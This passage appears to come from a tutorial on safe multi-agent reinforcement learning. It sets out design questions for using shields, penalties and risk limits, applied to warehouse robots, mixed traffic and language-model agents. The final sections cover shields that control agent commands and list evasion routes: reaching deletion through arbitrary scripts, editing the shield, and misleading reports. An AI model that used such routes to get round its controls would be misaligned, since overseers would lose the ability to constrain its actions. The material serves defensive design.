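1. How bad is one violation? If it only costs money and the designer can name a price, a penalty at that price is reasonable. If some rate of violations is acceptable, the requirement is a limit, and constrained learning or a policy computed under a risk limit fits better. If one violation could kill someone, or if the team learns on real machines, the designer should look for a guarantee.
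2. Can someone list everything relevant to safety that could happen next? If so, a shield is possible, and adding probabilities allows limits on risk. If not, the designer has to rely on learning and testing, and should restrict what the agents are physically or technically able to do.
3. How many agents can affect one another at once? For two or three, one central shield or plan may be enough. For more, separate shields work best if the agents have a natural order or repeated roles. Otherwise, the designer can change the layout so that fewer agents meet, or learn a plan and check it afterwards.
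4. Can the agents communicate at every step? If not, each needs its own shield, unless losing the connection can trigger a safe default such as stopping.
5. How much return can the owner give up? The way to find out is to compare the shielded team with a well-tuned penalised team that is about as safe. If the shield costs too much, the designer can refine its model, add promises between agents or allow a limited risk.

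A reward still has to make the team do its job, whatever the answers. For three typical teams, they might be:

| | Warehouse robots | Cars in mixed traffic | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | Damaged goods, or an injured worker | A death | Anything from a wasted search to a deleted database |
| Model | Good for robots, rough for people | Good for the car, poor for other drivers | Good for permissions, poor for the meaning of text |
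| Agents that interact at once | A few at each crossing | Varies from moment to moment | A few per shared file or account |
| Communication | Usually works, but can drop out | None with most human drivers | One program can see every command |
| Acceptable loss of return | Some delay | Some delay, but the car has to move | Large for irreversible actions, small for others |

Separate shields with fixed priority rules are a good choice for the warehouse. The fleet may have 50 robots, but if only four can meet at a crossing, the designer can compute shields for four and reuse them. A robot that loses its connection can stop, provided the other shields account for a stopped robot there. The reward covers deliveries, with a small penalty for blocking an aisle.

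The shield needs a separate rule for people, because one that allowed for any human movement would keep every robot parked. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop in one second, covering 1 metre. If people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, the robot has to start braking when someone is 3 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error and reaction time. Someone who runs towards the robot breaks the assumption about walking speed, so the owner should also limit the robot's speed wherever people work.

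Mixed traffic depends much more on learning. A worst-case shield would have to assume that any oncoming car might swerve, which would rule out ordinary driving. It is therefore reasonable to train the driving policy through self-play with varied penalties, then use a separate safety layer to check each planned path. The layer can give narrower guarantees, such as that the car won't hit the one in front if that car brakes no harder than a stated limit. Measuring the overall crash rate still requires testing, including among drivers who don't behave like copies of the policy.

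Software agents built on language models act in environments that are hard to model, but their commands are easy to control. If every command passes through one program, that program can act as a central shield and enforce rules such as "no deletion before a backup" and "no payment above $100 without a person's approval". Two agents that try to edit the same file face the doorway problem, which a lock solves by letting one finish first.

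A shield's rules have to cover what a command can do as well as its name. An agent that may run any script can delete the database without using the delete command, so the designer should offer narrow commands or run scripts where they can't reach anything valuable. The agents also must not be able to edit the shield. A shield can't detect whether a report misleads its reader, so human review and rewards based on human ratings have to address that.
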